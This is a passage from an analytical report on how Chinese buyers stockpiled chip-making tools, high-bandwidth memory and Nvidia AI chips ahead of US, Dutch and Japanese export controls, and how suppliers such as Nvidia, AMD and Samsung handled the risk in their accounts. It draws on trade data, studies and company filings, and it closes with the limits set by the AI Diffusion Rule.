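The October 2022 controls restricted American tools first. In late January 2023, the press reported that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow. Japan's rule took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch one on 1 September, though ASML could ship some restricted machines until the end of the year under existing licences. The United States announced a tighter version of its own rule on 17 October, which took effect on 17 November.

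China imported $4.3 billion of chip-making equipment in October 2023, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier. The Dutch and Japanese controls, which buyers had known about since the winter, are a better explanation for the rise than the latest American rule. Stockpiling before that rule, the cause given in Cao's *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*, is unlikely because companies order these machines many months ahead. The rule came out in the second half of October, so most of that month's deliveries must have come from earlier orders.

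October 2022 is also a poor baseline because the first American controls had just come out and suppliers were suspending work at Chinese factories. Imports that month were 27 per cent below those of October 2021, which implies about 3.3 billion dollars for the earlier month. Measured from October 2021, imports rose about 30 per cent in the two years to October 2023, compared with nearly 80 per cent in one year when measured from October 2022. They still rose in a weak market. Cao reports that China's imports of finished chips fell by 12.1 per cent in the first eleven months of 2023, so demand for tools was not simply following demand for chips.

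Dutch shipments show the clearest rush to beat a deadline. Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of lithography machine imports from the Netherlands in December 2023, the last month of ASML's licences and roughly ten times the figure for December 2022. Japanese shipments fit this pattern less well. China took at least half of Japan's exports of chip-making equipment in each of the three quarters from July 2023 to March 2024. Japan's rule was in effect for almost all of that period, so most of the machines must have been either licensed or not covered by the rule.

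The toolmakers' own accounts show China's share of sales rising and then falling.

| Company | Early 2023 | Autumn 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (machine sales only) | 8% | 46% | 49% | 27% |
| Lam Research | 22% | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Applied Materials | 17% | 44% | 45% | 31% |

*Each figure is for one quarter. Applied Materials' quarters end a month later than the others.*

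ASML gave its investors a different reason for the jump. For two years it had filled less than half of its Chinese orders because other customers came first, and when those customers postponed deliveries in 2023, it shipped the Chinese backlog. On this account, much of the equipment China received in 2023 had been ordered in 2022 or earlier. Those orders could include some stockpiling, but the 2023 controls can't have caused them. China's share of ASML's sales rose again, to 42 per cent, in the third quarter of 2025. If Chinese buyers had only moved their purchases forward, they would not have needed so much more two years later.

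In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write that when Washington tightens its rules on chipmaking tools, Japan and the Netherlands follow about six months later or not at all. Once the American rule is in force, Chinese buyers therefore know that a Japanese or Dutch one may follow. In the meantime, they write, Chinese companies place orders for years' worth of equipment with Japanese makers, which charge extra to expedite them.

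Patel and colleagues report that CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, expected the United States to put it on the Entity List and stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) reports that BIS left it off that December after Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron. CXMT was also adding capacity, so its purchases reflect both stockpiling and growth. The December 2024 rule covered some of the tools it bought, so it was right to worry about supply even though it was never listed.

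### A test with monthly trade data

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of controls from other causes. It uses monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between January 2017 and August 2024. The data cover 32 product codes for chips, wafers and equipment through four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. The study excludes measures aimed at named companies, so its results do not cover the Huawei episode.

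Their method resembles the difference-in-differences in the study of trade with Russia, except that they compare destinations instead of exporting countries. They compare the change in exports of a controlled tool to China with the change in exports of the same tool to other countries, which removes the effect of a worldwide boom in the tool. They also compare it with the change in exports to China of chip-related products that the rule did not cover, which removes the effect of a general rise in Chinese demand.

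American chip exports to China fell by about 22 per cent in the preferred estimate, which is only weakly significant, while American tool exports showed no clear change. Tool exports to China from the other countries rose by 66 per cent. The EU's rose by 139 per cent, Singapore's by 94 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent, while Taiwan's fell by 38 per cent.

The size of the main result depends on the method. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for each broad family of products, the estimate fell from 66 per cent to about 37 per cent. When they used an estimator designed for rules that start at different times, the average was about 22 per cent. All three estimates are positive, so the finding that other countries sold China more tools after the American controls is well supported. But the smaller estimates suggest that part of the 66 per cent came from a Chinese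 investment boom in the kinds of equipment that Washington had chosen to control.

Their month-by-month results better show when exports responded. Tool exports from these countries barely changed for seven months after a rule, then jumped, and by the tenth month were about two and a half times the level the comparison would predict. For the October 2022 round, the first to cover tools, the eighth month was June 2023, just before the Japanese rule took effect, and the tenth was August, just before the Dutch one did. If buyers were only replacing American tools, the rise should have started sooner. A rush to buy before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect would explain the delay, but so would delivery times of many months.

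Bonnet and colleagues say that fear of further controls probably sped up Chinese purchases, but they did not test this directly. They date each American rule from the day it took effect, not its announcement, and don't treat the Japanese and Dutch rules as events. They checked whether exports were already diverging in the ten months before each American rule, and report that none of the monthly estimates was significant. Their appendix contradicts this for tools, showing exports about a third higher than expected eight months before the rules, a significant difference. Seven of the nine monthly estimates before the reference month are positive, but one significant month in nine could easily be chance. The check therefore gives little evidence that buyers anticipated the American rules, and it can't show whether they anticipated the Japanese and Dutch ones.

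Customs data also can't show whether Chinese buyers chose the lithography machines most at risk from the controls, because a single product code covers both machines that need a licence and older ones that don't. Bonnet and colleagues misdate the HBM controls to November 2023, though this doesn't affect their estimates. Their data stop in August 2024, before the largest reported rush.

### High-bandwidth memory in 2024

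Chinese buyers had nine months of official signals that HBM controls were coming, by Grunewald and Akula's count. Three unnamed sources told Reuters, in an August 2024 report carried by the Taipei Times, that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year because they expected curbs. One of them said China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The plan for a country-wide control leaked that August, according to a CSIS passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. BIS published the rule on 2 December, and exporters had to comply fully by 31 December.

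Samsung had good reason to sell HBM to China. Most Chinese demand was for HBM2E, two generations behind the best memory then available, and Samsung had struggled to win orders from the leading American AI chip designers. It had few other buyers for this older memory, so nearly the whole price of a Chinese sale was extra profit. SK Hynix was busy supplying Nvidia. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, before any rule required it to, an early case of over-compliance.

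The best-known estimate of the rush, by Patel and colleagues, is that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. Including other suppliers and routes, they put the total at 13 million.

These numbers are much less certain than the tool figures. Patel and colleagues present them as their own estimates, without citing customs records or a named source. They also place the 7 million in a "1-month gap", but in the next paragraph they write that Samsung exported all it could "in that one quarter". Later accounts add little independent support. Grunewald and Akula repeat the 7 million and add 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement. The 6 million looks like the remainder of the 13 million, but SemiAnalysis attributes only 4.4 million of that remainder to Samsung.

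With those cautions, if Samsung shipped the other 4.4 million stacks evenly from January to November 2024, a normal month was about 400,000 stacks. December's 7 million was then about 17 times normal, and about 6.6 million of those stacks, or 94 per cent, were extra. If the 7 million covers the whole fourth quarter, Samsung shipped about 2.3 million a month in that quarter, nearly five times the 490,000 a month it shipped from January to September. Both baselines are too high because buyers had been stockpiling since the start of the year. They are further overstated if Samsung shipped some of the 4.4 million in 2023.

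Even the lower multiple is far larger than the increase in Huawei's supplies from TSMC in 2020. If the higher figure is right, Samsung must have had a large stock of finished or nearly finished memory, because a factory can't raise its output seventeenfold in a month. Samsung gave some indirect evidence of a rush in January 2025, when it told investors that HBM sales had grown strongly in the fourth quarter and would dip in the next, partly because of the American controls.

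The memory Samsung shipped in December alone would have covered more than fourteen months of Huawei's AI chip production at the rate expected for 2025. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, of which 653,000 would be the 910C model. A 910C uses eight stacks of memory and combines two of the processors found in the older 910B, so a 910B should need four. That makes about 5.8 million stacks for the year, or 490,000 a month. A buyer that keeps memory for so long must think running out would do serious harm, and for Huawei it would, because an AI processor is useless without memory.

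Smuggling has added an unknown amount to China's supplies of memory and AI chips, so records of legal shipments understate what Chinese companies have.

### Orders for Nvidia's A800 and H20

Nvidia designed the A800 and the more powerful H800 to comply with the October 2022 controls. In late June 2023 the press reported that Washington was considering restricting these chips too. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024.

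On 23 October, six days after announcing its tighter rule, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement for its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately. Four-fifths of the reported total was for chips that Nvidia now needed a licence to ship, so orders for delivery in 2024 lost most of their value as a stockpile.

Nvidia's revenue from China, including Hong Kong, rose from 2.7 billion dollars in the quarter that ended in July 2023 to 4.0 billion in the next, but its worldwide revenue grew almost as fast. China's share was 22 per cent in the spring quarter, 20 per cent in the summer and 22 per cent in the autumn. Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand from any of its customers that year. If Chinese companies were trying to buy more before the controls, they did little more than keep their usual share of Nvidia's sales.

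Something similar happened in 2025 with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the 2023 limits. Reports that the new administration was considering a ban appeared in late January. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, with no grace period.

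Actual sales did not follow the orders. Nvidia's Chinese revenue was about 5.5 billion dollars in the quarter that ended in January and 5.5 billion again in the quarter that ended in April. The second quarter had only about ten weeks of H20 sales before the cutoff, during which Nvidia sold 4.6 billion dollars' worth, so the weekly pace was probably somewhat faster than before. Most of the 16 billion remained undelivered. (Nvidia's losses on the chips it could no longer sell belong with the company accounts.)

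Some of the H20 orders would have come without any threat of a ban. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, and companies across China rushed to offer it to their own customers. The H20 suits this work, which needs a lot of memory. No record separates these orders from those prompted by the threat.

### How far above normal

The table sets the volume just before each cutoff against an earlier period. The comparisons are rough, because the available records differ.

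| Episode | Warning | Cutoff | Earlier volume | Volume before the cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's sales to China | From 2018; rule on 15 May 2020 | 14 September 2020 | NT$65 billion, April–June 2020 | NT$78 billion, July–September | 1.2 |
| Chip-making tools | From January 2023 | July to December 2023 | $3.3 billion, October 2021 | $4.3 billion, October 2023 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia's A800 and H800 (all Chinese sales) | June 2023 | 23 October 2023 | $2.7 billion, May–July | $4.0 billion, August–October | 1.5 |
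| Samsung's HBM | From early 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 0.4–0.5 million stacks a month | 2.3–7 million stacks a month | 5–17 |
| Nvidia's H20 (all Chinese sales) | January 2025 | 9 April 2025 | $5.5 billion, November–January | $5.5 billion, February–April | 1.0 |

The HBM ratio stands out, but it rests on the weakest evidence. If it is roughly right, supply explains the differences better than the strength of the warning does. Chinese buyers knew the H20 might be restricted and placed very large orders, but Nvidia's production was limited and the US government allowed no grace period. In December 2024, HBM buyers had a firm deadline four weeks away and a supplier with memory that few others wanted.

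Growing demand for AI weakens all of these comparisons from 2023 onwards, because sales would have risen from one period to the next anyway. For Nvidia, looking at China's share of worldwide sales partly corrects for this. That share was steady, and accounting for it removes nearly all of the apparent rush in 2023. No similar correction exists for HBM. But AI demand grows over months, so it can't explain a severalfold jump in the last weeks of a year followed by a drop. For tools, the main rival explanation is Beijing's programme of factory building, since companies building new factories buy tools whether or not they expect a ban. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on equipment went from almost nothing in 2022 to 7.3 billion dollars in 2024.

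Another test from the theory is whether purchases dip after the date. It is of little use here because most of these controls took effect, and a ban on sales causes a dip by itself.

### How long the stocks lasted

Manufacturers use up a phone chip or a stack of memory when they build a product, whereas an AI chip in a data centre keeps working for years. The same number of months' supply can therefore last for quite different lengths of time.

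Huawei's phone business used up its stock quickly. In August 2020 its consumer chief, Richard Yu, said that production of its best phone chips would end on 15 September (Fortune, 2020). *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) quotes an analyst who expected the stockpile to run out in the first half of 2021, six to nine months after the cutoff. Stockpiling helped cut the company's cash flow for 2020 by 61.5 per cent, to 5.4 billion dollars.

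Barrett's verdict is too harsh if applied to the stockpile alone. Huawei's phone sales abroad were already suffering because Google had withdrawn its apps in 2019, and more chips could not have fixed that. The stock lasted much longer in parts of the business that use fewer chips. People familiar with the base-station chips expected them to last through at least 2021. In March 2021 Huawei said that it could still satisfy its customers, especially businesses (Zhou and Ma, 2021, *Profitable Huawei to better serve clients*). A Huawei laptop launched in December 2023, more than three years after the cutoff, still contained a TSMC chip of the banned generation, according to a teardown described by TechPowerUp.

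The HBM stock lasted at least a year. Huawei internally estimated that it had enough for a year of production, according to CSIS sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. In February 2026, fourteen months after the cutoff, Grunewald and Akula wrote that Huawei was still relying mainly on memory stockpiled from Samsung and, to a lesser extent, SK Hynix.

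SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that a stock of 13 million memory stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910C chips if none were wasted. At the rates above, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.9 million stacks, leaving five million at the end of 2025. If three in ten chips fail after assembly, as Grunewald and Akula assume for domestic production, use rises to 11.2 million and fewer than two million are left. The smaller remainder is closer to the forecast of a shortage around the turn of the year. Other Chinese companies also held some of the memory, so Huawei's own supply may have been even tighter.

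Chinese internet companies have mostly told investors that they have enough AI chips. In November 2023, a month after the A800 cutoff, Baidu's chief executive said that its reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie model for one or two years. Tencent's president said that his company had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its own model. In May 2025, after the H20 ban, he said that Tencent had a strong stockpile, enough to train several more generations. Executives have an interest in reassuring investors, but Tencent did continue to release models. In November 2025, it told investors that its capital spending would be lower than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Its stock was apparently large enough for training but too small for all the services it wanted to run.

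DeepSeek did a lot with a fairly small number of chips. It reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had been unable to sell to China for fourteen months. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, also owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s. High-Flyer had assembled that cluster by 2021, before the United States restricted the A100, and its founder said curiosity about AI drove the purchases. DeepSeek's best-known chip reserve is therefore weak evidence of stockpiling against threatened controls, although it later served as a stockpile. The reserve also didn't meet all the company's needs, and Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek deliberately ran its R1 service slowly to save computing power.

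Tools may be the longest-lasting purchases. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it will struggle to raise output or move to newer generations. How much memory those tools will produce is uncertain. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Five months later, Grunewald and Akula's best guess for all Chinese manufacturers was about 7 million, enough for about 600,000 AI chips after allowing for failures. On either estimate, once the foreign stock was gone, Huawei would have too little memory in 2026 to repeat its 2025 shipments.

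## Company accounts: how chip suppliers prepare for expected controls

Estimates of Chinese stockpiles come mostly from outsiders, because Huawei and its suppliers do not publish the figures. The accounts of American chip companies are more reliable, because Nvidia and AMD must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter and can be punished for misleading investors. The reports show how much money each company still had at stake in China when the US government changed the rules, which is a rough guide to how seriously the company took the warnings.

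### What a quarterly report can and can't show

Inventory is the value of goods that a company has bought or made but not sold. Purchase commitments are amounts it has agreed to pay for goods not yet delivered. If a new rule makes either worthless, the company must subtract the loss from its profit as a write-down or charge. A chip supplier that believes a control is coming should reduce its inventory and sign fewer commitments, so a large charge suggests that it doubted the warning or thought the sales were worth the risk.

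Nvidia's company-wide supply commitments grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the last increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It does not break the figure down by country, though commitments on this scale imply great confidence in worldwide demand. Nvidia does report sales by region, but the quarterly report it filed in August (Nvidia, 2026) assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese company's purchases through a Taiwanese server maker count toward Taiwan's total. Each report also gives one sales figure for three months, which hides any rush in the last two weeks before a deadline.

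Reports also contain risk warnings, which companies write broadly because leaving out a danger can lead to a lawsuit. Old warnings tend to stay in. Nvidia's August 2026 report still describes the GAIN AI Act as a possible threat because the Senate passed it in October 2025, although Congress dropped it from the final defence package that December. A warning is therefore poor evidence of when a company began to worry.

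The more useful passages describe harm that has already happened. Nvidia writes that the mere possibility of more controls has reduced demand for its products and helped competitors whose chips look less likely to face limits, and that draft bills have hurt its business without becoming law. It says that after American proposals to require special features in chips, the Chinese government publicly asked whether Nvidia's H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, and customers held back. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. The company gives no figures for either effect, and it has lobbied against controls for years, so it has a motive to stress the damage. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, which gave it a separate reason to discourage purchases.

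### Chips that fit the rule

Each time Washington tightened its limits, Nvidia gave up what the rule measured and kept as much as it could of everything else.

| Chip | Rule it had to satisfy | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept | Licence needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | Speed of links between chips, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | The A100's computing power | October 2023 |
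| H800 | October 2022 | Speed of links, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second | The H100's computing power for AI work | October 2023 |
| H20 | October 2023 | TPP, from about 16,000 to under 2,400 | Fast links, and more memory than the usual H100 | April 2025 |

The strengths of Nvidia's compliant chips were a good guide to what the next limit would cover. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both high computing power and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links, as it did in the A800 and H800. The 2023 update dropped the link test and limited chips by computing power and its density on the chip, which caught both models. Nvidia then cut the computing power in the H20. In April 2025 the US government's notice to Nvidia covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two.

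Nvidia seems to have settled each design after it learned the terms of the controls, though sometimes before they were public. The government sent it a letter about the A100 and H100 in late August 2022, and BIS published its general rule on 7 October. Nvidia later said that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of that year, so it was responding to the private letter and probably did not wait for the published rule.

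The H20 appeared in press reports on 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the update. Three weeks is too short to design a chip from scratch, but the H20 is a Hopper processor, the same generation as the H100, with many of its units disabled, and Nvidia could decide late how many to disable. For a chip of the H20's density, the update's lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 scores about 2,370. This small margin suggests that Nvidia fixed the final specification after it knew the exact threshold. It may have begun the work earlier, since the press had been reporting a likely tightening since June.

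Nvidia also once designed a chip in anticipation of looser controls. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company was developing a China version of its newer Blackwell generation, more powerful than the H20, before Washington had agreed to any such sale. The Trump administration never agreed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Complying with American rules also created a legal risk in China. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker chips. In their view, this broke the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

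### The H20 charge

Nvidia did not wind down the H20 as the risk of a control grew. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) described it in November 2024 as the chip in the spotlight for the next control, five months before the licence notice. In its May results, Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations, almost as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it had sold that quarter before the notice. Computer Weekly reports that Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. The company expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales in the quarter to July, for a total of about $10.5 billion in less than four months.

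The charge was large because few other customers wanted the chip. Nvidia first expected to write off $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing materials, Fortune (2025) reported in June. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told the magazine that the H20 went to China because everyone else would choose something better, and that selling it cheaply in America could take sales from better chips. He was mostly right, but in the following quarter Nvidia made about $650 million in unrestricted H20 sales to a customer outside China, according to its August results (Nvidia, 2025). That let it reverse $180 million of the charge.

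These figures allow a rough estimate of how likely a ban had to be before Nvidia should have expected to lose money by building H20s. Suppose the stock and commitments, which cost $5.5 billion, would have supplied all $10.5 billion of lost sales. Nvidia would then have made $5 billion if no limit came, and it lost $4.5 billion when one did. Building was worthwhile as long as Nvidia put q, the chance of enforcement, below 5 ÷ 9.5, or about 53 per cent. That threshold is too high, because Nvidia was short of factory capacity and could have made other chips instead. If those chips would have earned a safe $3 billion, the threshold falls to about 21 per cent. Outsiders can't check how closely the stock matched the lost sales, so both thresholds are only rough, but they show that Nvidia could have taken the warnings seriously and still kept building.

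### Two relaxations that produced few sales

In July 2025 Nvidia said that the US government had promised to license the H20 after all. Late that month Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC, so the company initially acted as if the relaxation were real. Beijing then questioned the chip's security, and by late August the press reported that Nvidia had asked suppliers to stop work on it.

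Washington also announced in August that Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15 per cent of the proceeds from sales under the new licences, but it published no regulation requiring this (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia warned in a filing that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the quarter to October, though it said it might ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth if geopolitical issues were resolved. By the end of October it had sold about $50 million worth under the licences, at most 2.5 per cent of the amount it had said it might ship, according to a summary of its next filing by Game Industry Library (2025).

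The H200 was a bigger concession, because it is a full-strength Hopper chip that Nvidia also sells elsewhere. Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and the January 2026 rule moved applications to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the terms limited shipments to China and Macau to half the quantity that went to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to go through the United States for independent testing, which made them subject to a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia says it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers.

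Reuters reported at the end of December that Chinese buyers had responded by ordering more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. In early January it reported that Nvidia was asking Chinese customers to pay in full in advance, with no refunds or cancellations. Nvidia had absorbed the loss on the H20 itself, and these terms would have moved most of the risk of another ban to the buyers.

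Beijing then restricted purchases. In mid-January the press reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to import H200s. Later that month it reported that the government had let a few large companies order some. Nvidia said in its August filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licences for. It took a $0.4 billion charge on H200s in the six months to July, and licensed shipments made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the last three of those months. Sales of licensed Hopper products then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of data-centre revenue.

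On 17 November Colette Kress, the finance chief who had just become interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Around 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report in the Financial Express. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia had recorded less than $3.3 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the six months to October. Either Nvidia still owned most of the chips and may have to take another large charge, or the count is too high.

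Nvidia was more doubtful about the relaxation than Chinese companies, which wanted the chips and tried to order them. Its November outlook assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China. The H200 charge was a tenth the size of the H20 charge, but this is limited evidence of caution because Nvidia could sell unwanted H200s to other customers.

The United States can ban chip sales to China on its own, but its export licences are useful only if Beijing lets the chips in. If a supplier thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington will keep granting licences and a 20 per cent chance that Beijing will allow large-scale imports, the chance of normal sales is 16 per cent, assuming the two decisions are independent. The H200 episode is therefore weak evidence about Washington's credibility alone.

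### AMD's smaller version of the same bet

AMD did much the same on a smaller scale. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that AMD had asked American officials to clear a chip for China, and that the officials had found it too powerful to sell without a licence. AMD later offered the weaker MI308, which the April 2025 restrictions also covered. In the quarter to June 2025 it took a charge of about $800 million, roughly 10 per cent of its revenue. Nvidia's H20 charge was also about 10 per cent of a quarter's revenue, so neither company had been much more cautious than the other.

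AMD gained more from the relaxation than Nvidia did. It reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 and reversed about $360 million of its charge. Nvidia's $50 million covers only the period up to October, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. The Chinese government had publicly raised security questions about the H20, which may explain part of the difference. A charge can overstate the final loss, as AMD's did, because the company keeps the chips and may sell them if the rules change.

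### What share prices capture

Share prices move as soon as investors change their minds, so they could in principle react to a threat on the day it appears. The best-known study is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS added a Chinese company to one of its restricted lists, and the shares of 156 American companies that supplied those customers.

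An event study compares a share's actual return with the return predicted from its usual relationship to the wider market. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that relationship from the period between 150 and 50 trading days before each announcement, then added up the differences from 10 days before it to 20 days after. In the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers lost an average of 2.5 per cent, or $857 million each, which is about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers.

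The study measures the effect of announced listings, which usually take effect about five days later. It does not measure threats. In the ten days before the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 0.6 per cent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.3 per cent, so investors may not have anticipated the listings. The method would also miss any earlier fall, when rumours first spread.

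If investors had already put a probability q on a listing, the price would fall on the day of the listing by only (1 − q) times the full loss. With q at 0.4, a fall of 2.5 per cent would imply a full loss of about 4.2 per cent. But some of the fall may reflect investors' fear, prompted by the listing, that BIS may go after other customers next.

After BIS listed one of their customers, suppliers ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50 to 75 per cent more often than comparable exporters, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that a listing works as a "wake-up call" about future controls, and that suppliers also worry about customers reselling goods to listed companies. This is the closest evidence in the study to an effect of expected limits, because the lost business was still legal. But the researchers track these relationships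 through company filings, press releases and news reports, so a supplier that kept selling to a Chinese customer but stopped mentioning it would look as if it had withdrawn.

In the years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their workforce by 6.6 per cent relative to similar firms, while their capital spending did not clearly change. Within three years, they had not replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries. *Navigating Geopolitical Risk*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, finds that mutual funds holding the affected shares responded by selling shares of exporters to China. Both papers study responses to policies already introduced.

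Share prices can react to a threat that never takes effect. ASML's shares fell about 11 per cent on 17 July 2024, despite good results that day, after Bloomberg reported that Washington had warned allies of its toughest trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying China with advanced tools. The December 2024 rule then exempted tool exports from the Netherlands and Japan from its strictest extension. But Trump had also questioned American support for Taiwan in an interview published at the same time as the Bloomberg report, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 7 per cent that day. Only the difference of about four points is plausibly specific to ASML, and one day's trading isn't enough to confirm it.

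The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed 130 members between March and May 2025. About 40 per cent reported harm from US export controls, including lost sales, broken relationships with customers and a reputation for being unreliable suppliers. The survey provides little evidence of how chip companies plan for controls they expect, because the members come from many industries and reported harm that had already happened. However, the damage to reputation fits Nvidia's complaint that customers turn to suppliers less likely to face limits.

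### Shipping early or withdrawing early

Samsung's memory sales in late 2024 are the clearest case of a supplier shipping early, and Micron's exit in 2023 is a case of withdrawing early. In theory, shipping to a doubtful customer is worthwhile when the extra profit, M, exceeds the chance of punishment times its cost, p × F. We can roughly estimate these amounts for Nvidia from company accounts.

M was high for the H20 because the chip had almost no other buyers, and p was close to zero while the sales were clearly legal. Nvidia therefore kept selling until the day of the notice. Holding so much stock for a market that could close overnight may have been a mistake.

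By November 2026 the balance between profit and risk had changed. If licensed Hopper sales earned Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75 per cent, and the tariff took 25 per cent of the price, the $2.4 billion of quarterly sales brought in about $1.2 billion in profit. Nvidia's total gross profit that quarter was about $87 billion. If a violation, or the loss of officials' goodwill, would have cost it a tenth of one quarter's gross profit, a 14 per cent chance of that would have been enough to make the Chinese sales not worth the risk. The true margin on these older chips may have been lower, which would strengthen the case for leaving.

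Demand elsewhere also reduced M. Kress told analysts that the backlog for newer chips meant BIS's remote-access rule, released that week, would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also had reason to think F had risen. The Business Times reports that the board had removed Jensen Huang, the chief executive and most vocal advocate of exports to China, the week before, in a scandal linked to a US investigation into possible chip smuggling. The board then formed a committee on national security and export controls.

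All this is consistent with Nvidia withdrawing early, but it may have had few sales in China left to give up. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept the chips even before the halt. If Nvidia's customers could not import the chips, halting shipments was not over-compliance with American law. Nvidia could settle the question by explaining the halt, but it has not done so.

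## A natural experiment: the AI Diffusion Rule, published but never enforced

Most of the Chinese cases ended with a ban, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warning from that of the ban. The AI Diffusion Rule is a cleaner test because the Commerce Department dropped it two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025. Anything firms did about its caps in the four months after its release was therefore a response to the announcement. But BIS published the rule a week before a change of president, so firms had good reason to doubt that it would survive.

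### Who could buy how many chips

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy AI chips almost freely. Perkins Coie lists Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, in the most restricted group, where the existing near-ban continued. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries in the middle group. India, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Poland, Switzerland, Israel and the Gulf states were all in that group.

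The limits below come from the text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The last column converts them into Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

| Buyer | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any one buyer's small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All buyers in a middle-tier country that need a licence | 790 million for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gives the US assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
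| Approved national operator, per company and per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Approved operator from the US or an allied country | 7% of its own total in any one middle-tier country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company |

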